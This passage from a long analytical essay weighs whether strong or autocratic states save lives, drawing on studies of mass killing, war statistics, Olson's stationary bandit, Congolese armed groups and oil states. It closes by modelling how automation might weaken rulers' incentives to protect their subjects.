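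The break-even figure is the extra chance of mass killing compared with the government the country would otherwise have. That comparison can favour the strong state, because weak states suffer civil wars. If a weak state has a 1 percent yearly chance of a civil war that kills 2 percent of the population, preventing such wars saves another 20 lives per 100,000 people a year. In the 30-to-1 case, the break-even chance of a mass killing of 5 percent of the population then rises from 0.6 to about 1 percent.

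The real chance depends on how one counts. The world has had roughly 10,000 country-years of government since 1950. In that time, Cambodia and Rwanda clearly killed more than 5 percent of their people, and Burundi, Equatorial Guinea and Mao's China may have done so. That gives a yearly chance of 0.02 to 0.05 percent, far below the break-even chance for a country that starts with a homicide rate of 30. By this count, a strong state with average risks is well worth having in such a country.

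Rummel's totals lead to the opposite answer. If governments killed 72 of every 100,000 people a year, or even half that, they killed more than the 29 per 100,000 whom the imagined government would save. The answers differ because Rummel's period includes Stalin and Hitler, and because the worst killers ruled very large populations. Cooney's and Rummel's findings suggest that a ruler whom nobody can check poses a higher risk than an ordinary government, and neither average measures that risk.

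### Why averages mislead

Averages are unreliable when one event can outweigh hundreds of others, and researchers have studied this problem most closely for war. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The median war killed 7,900 soldiers, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. Above roughly 7,000 deaths, the sizes fit a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to about x^(−1.53). Under this law, wars with at least 10x deaths are only about 3.4 times rarer than wars with at least x, so the few largest wars account for most of the deaths.

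Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the first century, including the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. The largest were so deadly that a simple fit to the data implied an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because no conflict can kill more people than are alive. They therefore rescaled the data to remove this upper limit, fitted a curve to the largest conflicts, and converted the result back. They estimated that the true average death toll of large conflicts is about twice the recorded average. They also found that conflicts with at least 5 million deaths came about 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied widely, so several decades without one are weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

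The great powers have not fought a war on the scale of the world wars since 1945. This "long peace" would have to last about another hundred years before it counted as statistically significant evidence that large wars have become less likely, as many people think they have. Clauset tested it by keeping the dates of the 95 wars in the record and giving each one a size drawn at random from that record. About 62 percent of these simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940–2003. If nothing has changed, the chance of another war as large as the Second World War is 43 percent per century.

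The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate. *The Decline of Conventional War* (Spagat, 2023) quotes a warning that, if they haven't, a war deadlier than both world wars is "not at all unlikely" within the reader's lifetime. Consistent with this warning, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) found that fighting was about as likely to become ten times deadlier from one year to the next as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating.

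Other statisticians do find a change. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes, not just the largest, and concluded that their deadliness most likely changed around 1950. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports that Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel, who used a broader set of wars, also found a possible break around 1950. Other researchers have proposed the 1830s, 1910 and 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) adds the frequency of the word "anti-war" in books, which at best measures attitudes.

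Much of the disagreement is about whether to measure total deaths or deaths per head. Clauset counts total deaths and argues that dividing them by world population nearly always produces an apparent decline, because the population has grown so much. That is a fair point about whether humans have become less warlike, but pacification concerns each person's risk. The eight wars since 1816 that killed the most people per head of world population, civil wars included, had all begun by the end of 1950. The risk of dying in a war has therefore probably fallen since then, although there are too few very large wars to know whether another world war has become less likely.

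The same problem affects any judgement of a new regime. If its yearly chance of mass killing were at the break-even 0.58 percent, it would still have about a 75 percent chance of getting through its first fifty years without one. Observers would need about 515 years without a mass killing to be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance was below break-even. An early record of low homicide and no massacres is therefore very weak evidence that a regime is safe.

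Rare disasters can also favour consolidation, if one ruler could prevent great wars. The Second World War killed about 73 million soldiers and civilians, equivalent to 0.9 percent of the world's population today. Clauset's model implies one war of at least that size every 161 years, so preventing a war that size would save about 5.5 lives per 100,000 people a year. By the ledger's formula, that would justify an extra 0.1 percent yearly chance of a mass killing of 5 percent of the population. Preventing a nuclear war that killed a billion people, at the same frequency, would save about 76 lives per 100,000 people a year and justify an extra yearly chance of 1.5 percent. Nobody knows how often such a war would occur, so the ledger can't settle the question for the whole world.

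### What a death count omits

A count of deaths leaves out the harm that states do to people they don't kill. By 1870 the Nyiginya kingdom had turned most Rwandans into something close to serfs, who owed their patrons food and labour. About 18 million people passed through Stalin's camps and labour colonies, and most of them survived but lost years to imprisonment.

Fear is even harder to count, because a government that people fear enough may hardly need to kill anyone. Saudi Arabia's few hundred executions could reflect restraint or how few people dare to resist. In Rwandan villages with a longer history under the kingdom, people attend public meetings as often as elsewhere but are less likely to speak. The fall in homicide also understates the good a state does by ending private violence. Where feuds and robbery are common, many people are beaten or raped for each one killed, and others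 stay away from their fields or the roads.

These harms could easily outweigh the lives saved. If each of the 29,000 people the imagined government saves every year would otherwise have lost 40 years of life, it saves about 1.2 million years of life annually, or a little over four days per person when spread over 100 million people. If living under the government made a year worse for the average person by more than the value of four days of life, the loss would exceed the gain even if the government never killed anyone.

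## What made rulers protect their subjects or prey on them

Whether a takeover saves lives depends on how likely the new ruler is to turn on his subjects, and rulers have varied widely in this. The Tokugawa kept Japan out of large wars for two centuries, while Leopold's agents in the Congo burned villages to get rubber. Economists and political scientists mostly explain these differences by what rulers stood to gain or lose. The simplest such explanation assumes a ruler who wants only money.

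### Olson's bandits

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, started from a puzzle about China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people he ruled heavily, but he also used his army against bandits and defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Most of Feng's subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them continually while the bandits soon moved on.

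Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything he can, since the next gang will take whatever he leaves. People who expect to lose everything produce very little. A bandit who can hold a territory and keep other thieves out collects more in total by taking only part of what people produce, because they then keep working and saving. He also has a reason to forbid murder, since the victims pay him taxes, and to fund anything that raises output enough for the extra taxes to cover the cost. Olson calls this stake in the whole society's output an "encompassing interest".

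Olson thought bands of 50 to 100 people can keep the peace by agreement, because each family gets a large share of the benefit. In a society of a million, a person who helps to keep order gets only about a millionth of the benefit of his effort, so hardly anyone volunteers. He knew of no large society in which individuals had created order by agreement. The Swiss and Dutch unions don't contradict him, because the communities that joined them already had governments.

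The stationary bandit raises taxes until a further increase would shrink output so much that he collected less. If people produce in proportion to the share they keep, then a tax rate t brings in revenue proportional to t(1 − t), which is highest when t is one half. Suppose the ruler takes half, and that at this tax rate his subjects produce

output = 2A√G

where G is what he spends on order (courts, patrols and soldiers) and A measures how productive people are. The square root means that each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before. The ruler ends up with A√G − G, which is largest when G = A²/4. For the ruler and his subjects together, the best choice maximises 2A√G − G, which gives G = A². With A at 100, the results are as follows.

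| | No order | Ruler's choice | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on order | 0 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Output | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Ruler's income after paying for order | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Subjects' income after tax | 0 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

The ruler spends a quarter of the ideal amount because he pays the whole cost of order but gets only half the benefit. He stops when one more unit of spending would add less than two units of output. Olson's general rule is that a ruler stops when another unit of spending would add less output than the reciprocal of his share, which is three units for a ruler who collects a third. A ruler with a smaller share therefore provides less protection, and if this one could collect only a tenth of the same output, he would spend 100 on order.

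*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1998, a reprint of a 1996 article) extended the argument to democracy. Even if a majority is as self-interested as an autocrat, it redistributes less to itself than he would when it earns its living in the market, because it loses wages as well as tax revenue if output falls. If it earns a large enough share of the national income, it redistributes nothing and provides the ideal level of public goods.

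Olson disliked the phrase "predatory state". He compared the stationary bandit to a rancher, who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf, which only eats its prey. But ranchers slaughter cattle when the animals are worth more dead, and Olson's account of short time horizons has much the same logic. A ruler gains by seizing any asset worth more now than the taxes it would bring him over the rest of his reign. If a herd is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax, then, leaving interest aside, a ruler who expects to last twenty years would collect more by taxing the herd than by seizing it, but one who expects to last five would not. If a ruler faces the same chance of losing power every year, he gains by seizing the herd when that chance is above 10 percent, because at 10 percent he can expect to last ten years on average.

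A patient autocrat can promise never to seize anything, but no court can hold him to it, so his subjects invest less than they would under a government that has to obey the law. Olson thinks this explains why people sincerely wished their kings long life and accepted hereditary succession, even though the king's son was almost never the ablest candidate. A king who cares about his heirs has a reason to look beyond his own death. But Olson found no long unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property.

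The model explains why a selfish ruler might protect people who produce something he can tax. But in this model he has no reason to protect people who cost him more than they bring in, which becomes important if machines do most of the work.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Historians can rarely show that the chance to tax caused stationary bandits to protect their subjects, though they can find such rulers almost anywhere in the past. Eastern Congo allows a better test. The central government lost control of much of the region in the 1990s, and dozens of armed groups moved in. One of them later taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages, took censuses, punished theft and sold beer as a state monopoly.

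Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 mining sites in Congo from 1995 onwards. His surveyors spent a week in each village, interviewed households in private and checked the answers against those of local elders. He compared places with different minerals as world prices changed. In 2000, Sony's new PlayStation 2 set off a rush for coltan, an ore used in electronics, and its price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Events in Congo did not cause the price rise, so it works somewhat like an experiment.

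Armed groups responded by settling at coltan mines, where they taxed the ore and protected the miners. The effect was concentrated near the airstrips traders used to fly the ore out. Doubling the world price raised a combined measure of taxation, protection and exclusive control at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations, a modest effect.

Gold had a different effect because miners can hide it. A coltan miner produces around 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in sacks past the armed group's customs post. A gold miner finds a few grams at most and can swallow them. When the gold price rose steeply after 2006, armed groups mostly settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent the earnings. They sold permits to work in the mines, taxed the food markets and set up tax offices. Doubling the gold price raised the measure of control and protection in these villages by 0.33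 standard deviations.

Competition for the right to tax also brought violence, and, as with the conquest states, protection came after a fight over who would provide it. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with about 25 in gold areas.

The benefits also depended on which group took control. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare by cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. Welfare rose when a militia or members of the Congolese army controlled a village, but not when a group representing foreign interests did. Each kind of group claimed to protect the mines in 62 to 69 percent of the years it held them. Sánchez de la Sierra suggests that the militias and the army cared more about the population. That is plausible, but some details don't fit it well. The gain came mainly from regional militias, which villagers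 saw as legitimate in only 20 percent of cases. Villagers trusted village militias most, but the effect of those militias was not statistically significant. Cattle purchases and weddings are also only indirect evidence about violent death.

*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the effect of a ruler's time horizon. It examined villages in the Basile chiefdom that the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group, had controlled since 2005. Some of the group's founders had taken part in the 1994 genocide. The group charged the average household about $65 a year and ran courts. Villages under its control were attacked half as often as others, while its fighters raided villages they did not control.

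In 2009 the Congolese army drove the FDLR out of these villages but didn't leave enough soldiers to guard them. The rebels moved to the nearby forest and came back to steal. The yearly chance that they would attack a village they had once taxed rose from 7 to 24 percent and stayed high for four or five years. The yearly rate of kidnapping rose by 24 percentage points and that of rape by 18. Revenge seems an unlikely motive, since the rebels avoided villages with soldiers in them and used informants to find valuables. One villager explained that armed men who can't stay in a place pillage it because "there is nothing for them to save".

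Only 18 of the surveyed villages were in Basile, so the exact figures are uncertain. The pattern is still strong evidence for Olson's theory, because many of the men who robbed the villagers had previously protected them. It also illustrates the danger of removing a ruler without replacing him. A peace agreement that gave other rebels posts in the army caused no such rise in attacks, but it showed that rebellion could be rewarded, and more armed groups formed in later years.

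### Where the money comes from

If a ruler protects people because he lives off them, he should protect them less when he has another source of income. The political scientist Margaret Levi developed the point in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). Forcing people to pay is expensive because a ruler needs spies, collectors and soldiers. People pay more readily when they think the ruler will keep his side of the bargain and that their neighbours are paying too. Levi calls this compliance "quasi-voluntary" because the ruler still punishes those who refuse. A ruler who wants such compliance has to provide something in return.

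The widest historical evidence comes from Richard Blanton and Lane Fargher's *Collective Action in the Formation of Pre-Modern States* (2008). They scored 30 premodern states from several continents on public services, quality of administration and limits on rulers. States that relied on taxes from ordinary people tended to score higher than states whose rulers lived off royal estates, slaves, plunder or control of long-distance trade. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only 30 cases and the scoring involved a lot of judgement. Causation could also run the other way, since people pay taxes more willingly to a government that already serves them.

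The Congo study has better evidence on cause. When the coltan price rose, armed groups that controlled coltan mines dismantled the courts and tax offices they had been running in nearby villages. Their customs posts at the mines earned more, so they stopped investing in the villagers. The effect was stronger when Sánchez de la Sierra compared each group with itself over time, which rules out worse groups moving in as the explanation.

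Stalin is the main counterexample. His government depended on the grain and labour of Soviet citizens, but it took so much grain in 1932 and 1933 that millions of them starved. A ruler who needs what people produce may not need their consent if he can take it by force. The oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf are exceptions in the other direction. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have long lived mainly on oil and gas, yet they give their citizens generous services and have very low homicide rates. They are probably the best historical support for the hope that rulers who don't need their people's taxes may still treat them well. But they have few citizens, most of their workers are foreigners with far weaker rights, and their ruling families depend on foreign allies. In Equatorial Guinea, oil made the president's family rich while most people stayed poor.

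### How many supporters a ruler needs

Rulers also need supporters to stay in power, and these may be a tiny part of the population. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues made this the central idea of *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), where they call a ruler's essential supporters the "winning coalition".

Suppose a ruler has a million coins to spend on staying in power, and that spending them on courts and policing would give everyone in the country the equivalent of 50 coins. If he needs 100 supporters, he can give each of them 10,000 coins, so he buys their loyalty and neglects courts and policing. If he needs more than 20,000, an equal share is less than 50 coins, so courts and policing please them more. Supporters also cost less to keep when he can easily replace them, since a party official who knows that a thousand others want his job will not ask for much.

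Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues illustrate this with Leopold II, who ruled both Belgium and the Congo. In Belgium he governed with an elected parliament, which restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote during his reign. In the Congo he needed only a small armed force and the agents who collected rubber. It is rare to be able to compare the same ruler under two systems, but Leopold's racism and his distance from the victims could also explain the difference.

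Their statistical comparisons, which link larger coalitions to more public services, are disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that most of the results disappear under a standard control for democracy, so coalition size may explain little beyond what elections already explain. Rulers can also change how many people they depend on. Smith (2023) treats this as part of the theory and tests how governments become more or less accountable as their leaders come to fear a revolt or a coup.

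A large ruling coalition protects its own members but may do nothing for outsiders. In the 1850s, California's elected government paid militias that hunted and killed Native Americans, who could not vote. Conversely, Tokugawa Japan stayed at peace even though a narrow warrior class ruled it.

### Whether people can leave

A ruler whose subjects can leave has to treat them well enough to keep them. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the anthropologist and political scientist James C. Scott describes this pattern in Southeast Asia. Land was plentiful and people were scarce, so a king's strength depended on how many farmers he could keep near his capital. When he demanded too much grain or labour, they fled to the hills, where his soldiers had difficulty following.

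The political scientist David Stasavage argues in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020) that rulers' behavior also depended on what they knew about their subjects' output. Using records of societies around the world, he argues that early rulers shared power with councils mainly where they had no bureaucracy to tell them what people produced, and where people could move elsewhere. These rulers had to get their subjects' agreement to collect what they could not find and take. The Congolese gold miners had a little of the same leverage because they could hide their output, and armed groups that wanted a share of it had to build more of a government than the coltan groups did.

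In Morris's theory, caging made states possible, and therefore pacification. If Scott and Stasavage are right, it also removed one of the main reasons for rulers to treat their subjects gently.

People's ability to leave protects them only if their ruler can't take it away. Russian peasants could escape to the open steppe, and landlords who were losing workers wanted the government to stop them. A law code of 1649 bound the peasants to their lords permanently and removed the time limit on hunting down runaways. The kings Scott describes did something similar when they raided their neighbours for captives. Leaving can save lives even when it doesn't restrain the ruler. More than half of Germany's roughly 500,000 Jews emigrated between 1933 and the start of the war, and many others would have gone if other countries had let them in.

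### Rival states

Rival states matter partly because people who want to leave need somewhere to go. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe benefited because nobody rebuilt the Roman Empire. Europe's many rulers fought one another constantly and needed money and soldiers to survive. They had to bargain for these with nobles, towns and merchants, who gained parliaments and rights in return. A writer or banker persecuted by one king could often work for another.

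The best evidence for this is a comparison of western Europe with China, where one dynasty after another reunited the country and no comparable parliaments developed. But it is only one comparison, and the two regions differed in many other ways. China's later dynasties also taxed their people quite lightly, which we would not expect if unchecked rulers maximised revenue. Tokugawa Japan had hardly any contact with rival states and was more peaceful than Europe.

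Rivalry also kills people. The Holy Roman Empire lost perhaps a fifth of its population in the Thirty Years' War of 1618–48, mostly through hunger and disease. Fear of a rival can also make a government attack its own people, as Rwanda's did in 1994 while it was losing to a rebel army. Rivals seem to help subjects most when they threaten a ruler's income and reputation without making him think that part of his own population is about to destroy him.

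### Organised society

Rulers also behave differently when their subjects can organise against them. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) models this as a contest between the elite that controls the state and everyone else. In each period, both sides decide how much to invest in their own strength, which determines how much the economy produces and how they divide it. A side below a certain level of strength needs more resources to make the same gain.

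In the model, if the state starts far ahead of society, citizens give up trying to compete. The elite then has little reason to invest further, so the state dominates its people but has only moderate state capacity (the ability to tax, administer and police). If society starts far ahead, the state never develops. If the two are about equal, each keeps investing to stay level with the other, and both become strong. This last result is surprising because most theories assume that a state becomes capable by defeating its opponents.

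Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three outcomes with Prussia, Montenegro and Switzerland. Prussia's landowning nobles and militarised monarchy dominated the peasants. Montenegro's clans refused to let any ruler coerce them, and blood feuds were extremely common. Its first written law code allowed a man to kill anyone who had just struck him (quoted in Acemoglu and Robinson 2017, an earlier version of the paper). Swiss peasants were freer than Prussian ones and lived alongside independent towns. Their communities built a state from below, partly to stop feuds. England also fits this pattern. By 1700 about 50,000 men, 5 percent of adult males, held parish office, and the national Poor Laws copied measures first tried in Norwich. This may help explain why homicide fell early in England even though its kings had few officials of their own.

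These cases illustrate the model more than they test it. Acemoglu and Robinson use power, strength and capacity interchangeably, and acknowledge that it is hard to match their model's investments to real data. The three countries also started out differently, and once the outcome is known, one can always say which side must have been stronger. The model does help explain why outside threats have mixed effects. A threat that strengthens the government may bring a weak state into balance with its society, but it may tip an already balanced one into despotism.

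Olson thought democracy emerged where several groups had overthrown an autocrat and none was strong enough to replace him. His example is England after 1688, where the winners couldn't dominate one another or split the country into separate small tyrannies, so they settled for a parliament, independent judges and a bill of rights.

Germany between the wars is a difficult case for the view that an organised society protects people from predatory rulers. It had many clubs, unions and associations, and Shanker Satyanath and colleagues found in *Bowling for Fascism* (2017) that the Nazi Party recruited members faster in towns with more of them. Organisations can help people resist a predatory movement, but they can also help it spread.

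### How dictators lose power

All these pressures work better if a ruler can lose power. Olson was pessimistic about revolt because each citizen would bear the risk of rebelling but share the benefit with everyone else. People can therefore suffer terribly for decades without overthrowing a determined autocrat. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means in the decades after the Second World War.

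| How they fell | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising or public pressure for democracy | 62 | 20% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Zhu (2024), in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, found a similar share in different data, with coups making up 246 of 374 irregular exits. When the count also includes dictators who died in office or left under their own country's rules, coups account for only about a third of exits.

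On these figures, a typical dictator had more to fear from his officers than from the public, so he had more reason to pay the officers than to protect the public. This has changed somewhat. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, extended Svolik's data to 2012. Coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than 10 percent in the decade before 2012. The share who fell to revolts rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War. Democracy followed 45 percent of successful revolts and 10 percent of successful coups.

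A coup needs only a handful of people, while a revolt needs tens of thousands. A revolt also usually succeeds only if some soldiers and officials refuse to suppress it. The Tunisian and Egyptian armies resisted calls for a brutal crackdown in 2011, but Syria's security forces, which had clan ties to the regime, defended it. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz expect rulers who fear revolt to restrict civil liberties more, so a growing threat of revolt can make people's lives worse for a time.

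This condition is in tension with Olson's time horizon. Fear of removal should make a ruler treat his subjects better, but a ruler who expects to fall soon has a reason to take everything now. In the herd example, a ruler with a 15 percent yearly chance of losing power in a coup would seize the herd, however his subjects felt about him. The threat of removal protects people only if harming them makes removal more likely. Elections can work this way, but the threat of a coup over pay or promotions does not. Courts can also protect property and contracts for much longer than any politician's term.

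Rulers can kill as many people over imagined threats as over real ones. Stalin had no serious rival left by 1937, but he feared conspiracies, and his police executed about 680,000 people in two years. Secure rulers have not always been gentler. *The rise predicts the fall* reports that leaders who overthrew an entire regime with a strong and loyal following were much less likely to be ousted afterwards than leaders who came to power by ordinary succession or a reshuffle among elites. Mao won power through such an overthrow and ruled until he died, and tens of millions of people starved under his policies.

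Some of the worst periods of rule ended only when the ruler died. Within months of Stalin's death in 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners, and the Cultural Revolution ended after Mao died in 1976. Military defeat ended others. Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge, Tanzania overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda, and the Allies destroyed Nazi Germany. A rebel army that had invaded from Uganda stopped the genocide in Rwanda. Foreign intervention accounts for only 5 percent of Svolik's cases, but it seems to matter far more for the regimes that kill the most, because they have usually destroyed anyone at home who could have stopped them.

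### Rulers who did not maximise revenue

In *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximising business, which Stalin and Mao were not. Both securely controlled a vast territory and had every financial reason to keep its people alive and working, so Olson's theory predicts that they would have been among the better autocrats.

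Earlier rulers also gave up revenue for the sake of their beliefs. Between 1609 and 1614, Spain expelled roughly 300,000 Moriscos, the descendants of Muslims whom earlier kings had forced to convert. The Moriscos had farmed much of Valencia, and their expulsion ruined many estates there. In February 1943, just after losing the battle of Stalingrad, the Nazis rounded up Jewish workers from Berlin's arms factories and sent thousands of them to Auschwitz.

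Belief has also sometimes restrained rulers. Ashoka, who ruled most of India in the third century BCE, conquered the kingdom of Kalinga and then had inscriptions carved expressing remorse for the 100,000 people he said had died there. He kept Kalinga but declared that he would seek no more conquests of that kind.

Olson allowed for some motives of this sort. He wrote that most of the harm autocrats do to society comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains. But if we add racial purity or the triumph of communism to the list of things rulers spend their revenue on, the theory fits anything a ruler might do and no longer predicts that he will protect his subjects. It seems better to treat revenue as one strong motive, which explains the behavior of Congolese militias well and probably that of many kings, and to look at beliefs separately. Rulers' beliefs matter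 most where the other checks are weak and people are used to obeying, as in the Rwandan districts that Heldring studied.

### Conditions to check in a new case

Nobody has measured how much each of these conditions matters, and the counterexamples suggest that none is enough alone. They can also work against one another. For example, a serious foreign threat can give a government a reason to crush the organisations that restrain it. One can check the following for any new ruler or regime.

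1. How much of the ruler's income would disappear if ordinary people stopped working or refused to pay, and whether he could collect it by force anyway.
2. How long the ruler expects to stay in power, and whether he has reason to care what happens afterwards.
3. How many people he has to keep satisfied, how easily he can replace them, and which groups he can safely ignore.
4. Whether people can leave or hide what they produce, whether he can stop them, and whether anywhere else will take them in.
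5. Whether independent states exist that could shelter his opponents or defeat him, and whether he sees part of his own population as their allies.
6. Whether courts, local governments, churches, unions or other bodies outside his control are strong enough to block him.
7. Who could remove him, whether harming the public makes removal more likely, and whether soldiers and officials can refuse his orders.
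8. What he and his closest supporters believe, especially whether they regard any group under their rule as an enemy, and whether they have already accepted heavy costs to act on such beliefs.

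## Which of those conditions would AI remove?

Most of the eight conditions matter because rulers need people. A soldier can refuse an order, a peasant can hide grain and a taxpayer can bargain, and a ruler can't easily replace them all. He could replace them if AI systems and robots could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers. AI already does a lot of programming and office work, but every army and tax office still depends on people, so nobody has observed a state that can do without them. The arguments therefore rest on theory and a few partial precedents, the best of which are probably countries that depend on oil revenue.

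### Income from machines

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens largely because they depend on them for taxes, labour and military service. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, the government could live by taxing the companies that ran them, and it would have less reason to educate people or listen to them. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies and governments that didn't replace people with cheaper or better machines would lose out to those that did. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe the same loss of incentive in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, and suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent from oil.

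Olson's selfish ruler offers a way to check the argument. In the earlier example he took half of an output of 2A√G, where A is how productive people are and G is the amount of order he provides. Now let M be his income from machines and c the cost of each unit of order, which was 1 before. He keeps

M + A√G − cG

which is largest when G = (A ÷ 2c)². The table starts from A = 100.

| | Before AI | Machine income added | People a tenth as productive | Order also ten times cheaper |
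|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of order | 2,500 | 2,500 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Spending on order | 2,500 | 2,500 | 25 | 250 |
| People's output | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ruler's income from the people, after paying for order | 2,500 | 2,500 | 25 | 250 |
| People's income after tax | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 500 |

Machine income alone makes no difference, because M doesn't appear in the formula for G. However rich the ruler is, he gains by spending a coin on order whenever it brings him more than a coin in tax. This counts against the simplest version of the intelligence curse. The Congolese armed groups did dismantle their village courts when coltan became more valuable, but that may be because they had a limited number of men and wanted them at the mines. A ruler with AI staff might not face that limit.

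If the value of human work falls so that people are a tenth as productive, the ruler cuts his spending on order a hundredfold, from 2,500 to 25. If he kept spending 2,500, his half of their output would be only 500, and he would lose 2,000. Their output also falls a hundredfold, because they are less productive and there is less order.

If order also becomes ten times cheaper, its level returns to 2,500. People are then as well protected as before AI, though they earn a tenth as much. Such a fall in the cost of order is a serious possibility. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, quotes a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. In the example, people become less protected only if the value of their work falls faster than the cost of policing.

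Human work might also become more valuable. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it examines, workers' share of output is larger than the share that would maximise their wages. A technology that reduced this share would therefore raise wages. If AI doubled people's productivity, Olson's ruler would quadruple the order he provides, to 10,000. But these estimates assume a competitive economy, which someone who controlled most of the AI might not preserve. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified scenario, wages also grow at first but collapse shortly before machines can do everything, so rising wages early in automation are weak evidence about its eventual outcome.

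The example leaves out other uses for the land and energy that people need. Before AI, the ruler earned 2,500 from his people. In the last column he earns 250. If machines could earn him 300 from the same land and electricity, he would profit by moving the people off the land. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure through prices, as AI companies outbid households for land, energy and raw materials.

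Something similar happened in the Scottish Highlands. Clan chiefs had valued their tenants partly as fighting men. After the British government broke the clans' military power in 1746, chiefs increasingly acted as ordinary landlords, and over the next century many of them evicted their tenants to make room for sheep. The evictions caused great misery but relatively few violent deaths, partly because the tenants could move to the coast, the cities or North America.

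### What oil states show

Oil gives a ruler income that depends on very few workers, which is why Drago and Laine use it as their main comparison for AI. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar oil and gas income per head between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had one autocratic ruler from the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use before governments lose the incentive to pass one, lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Oman's fall in child deaths is hard to reconcile with that, and the comparison with oil is less one-sided than the proposal implies.

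Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to what rulers feared. Oman's previous sultan had oil income but spent little of it on the public. His son Qaboos overthrew him in 1970, during a rebellion, and began building schools and clinics to win people over. Eibl and Hertog tested the idea worldwide. Over the fifteen years after an organised movement began trying to take over the central government, secondary-school enrolment in oil states was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without such a threat. Inequality in health care and education also fell. Threats from separatists had no such effect, and neither did threats to governments without oil, which had less money to spend on both soldiers and schools.

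Adding the risk of revolt to the ruler example shows how oil wealth and fear together can make a ruler generous. Suppose he earns 1,000,000 a year from machines, and neglecting his people adds one percentage point to the yearly chance that they overthrow him. His expected loss is at least 10,000 a year, so he would spend up to 10,000 to keep them content, four times what he spent on order before AI. When revolt is possible, machine income makes him more generous because he has more to lose. But if automated police cut the added chance to a hundredth of a percentage point, keeping people content is worth only about 100 to him.

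Drago and Laine think AI will let a government spot nearly every serious threat, and that cheap armed drones could make uprisings hopeless. They also think a ruler who has bought off his people can always go back to repression. Eibl and Hertog are more hopeful that he won't, because cutting benefits gives opponents something to rally around. But this protects people only if opponents are able to rally. Oman is therefore a better precedent for a rich ruler who is afraid than for one who is secure.

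Researchers also disagree about whether oil keeps dictators in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and found in 2011 that it does not. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the pattern changed around 1980. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it became democracies more than twice as often, and five times as often if only larger producers were counted as oil states. The likely reason is that foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry.

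If this is right, the effect of AI on government will depend on who collects the income. Profits spread over many firms and shareholders would give a ruler less independence than profits that went straight to his treasury. A single AI company that kept all the profits would itself be a concentration of power.

Menaldo has since argued that weak institutions cause most of the trouble people blame on oil, and that oil can even help weak states develop. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner suggest that the political harm may be limited to particular times or places, since the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and remained democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. It now gets about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. The leading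 AI companies are in the United States, an old democracy, and in China, which has never been one, so AI could affect the two countries very differently.

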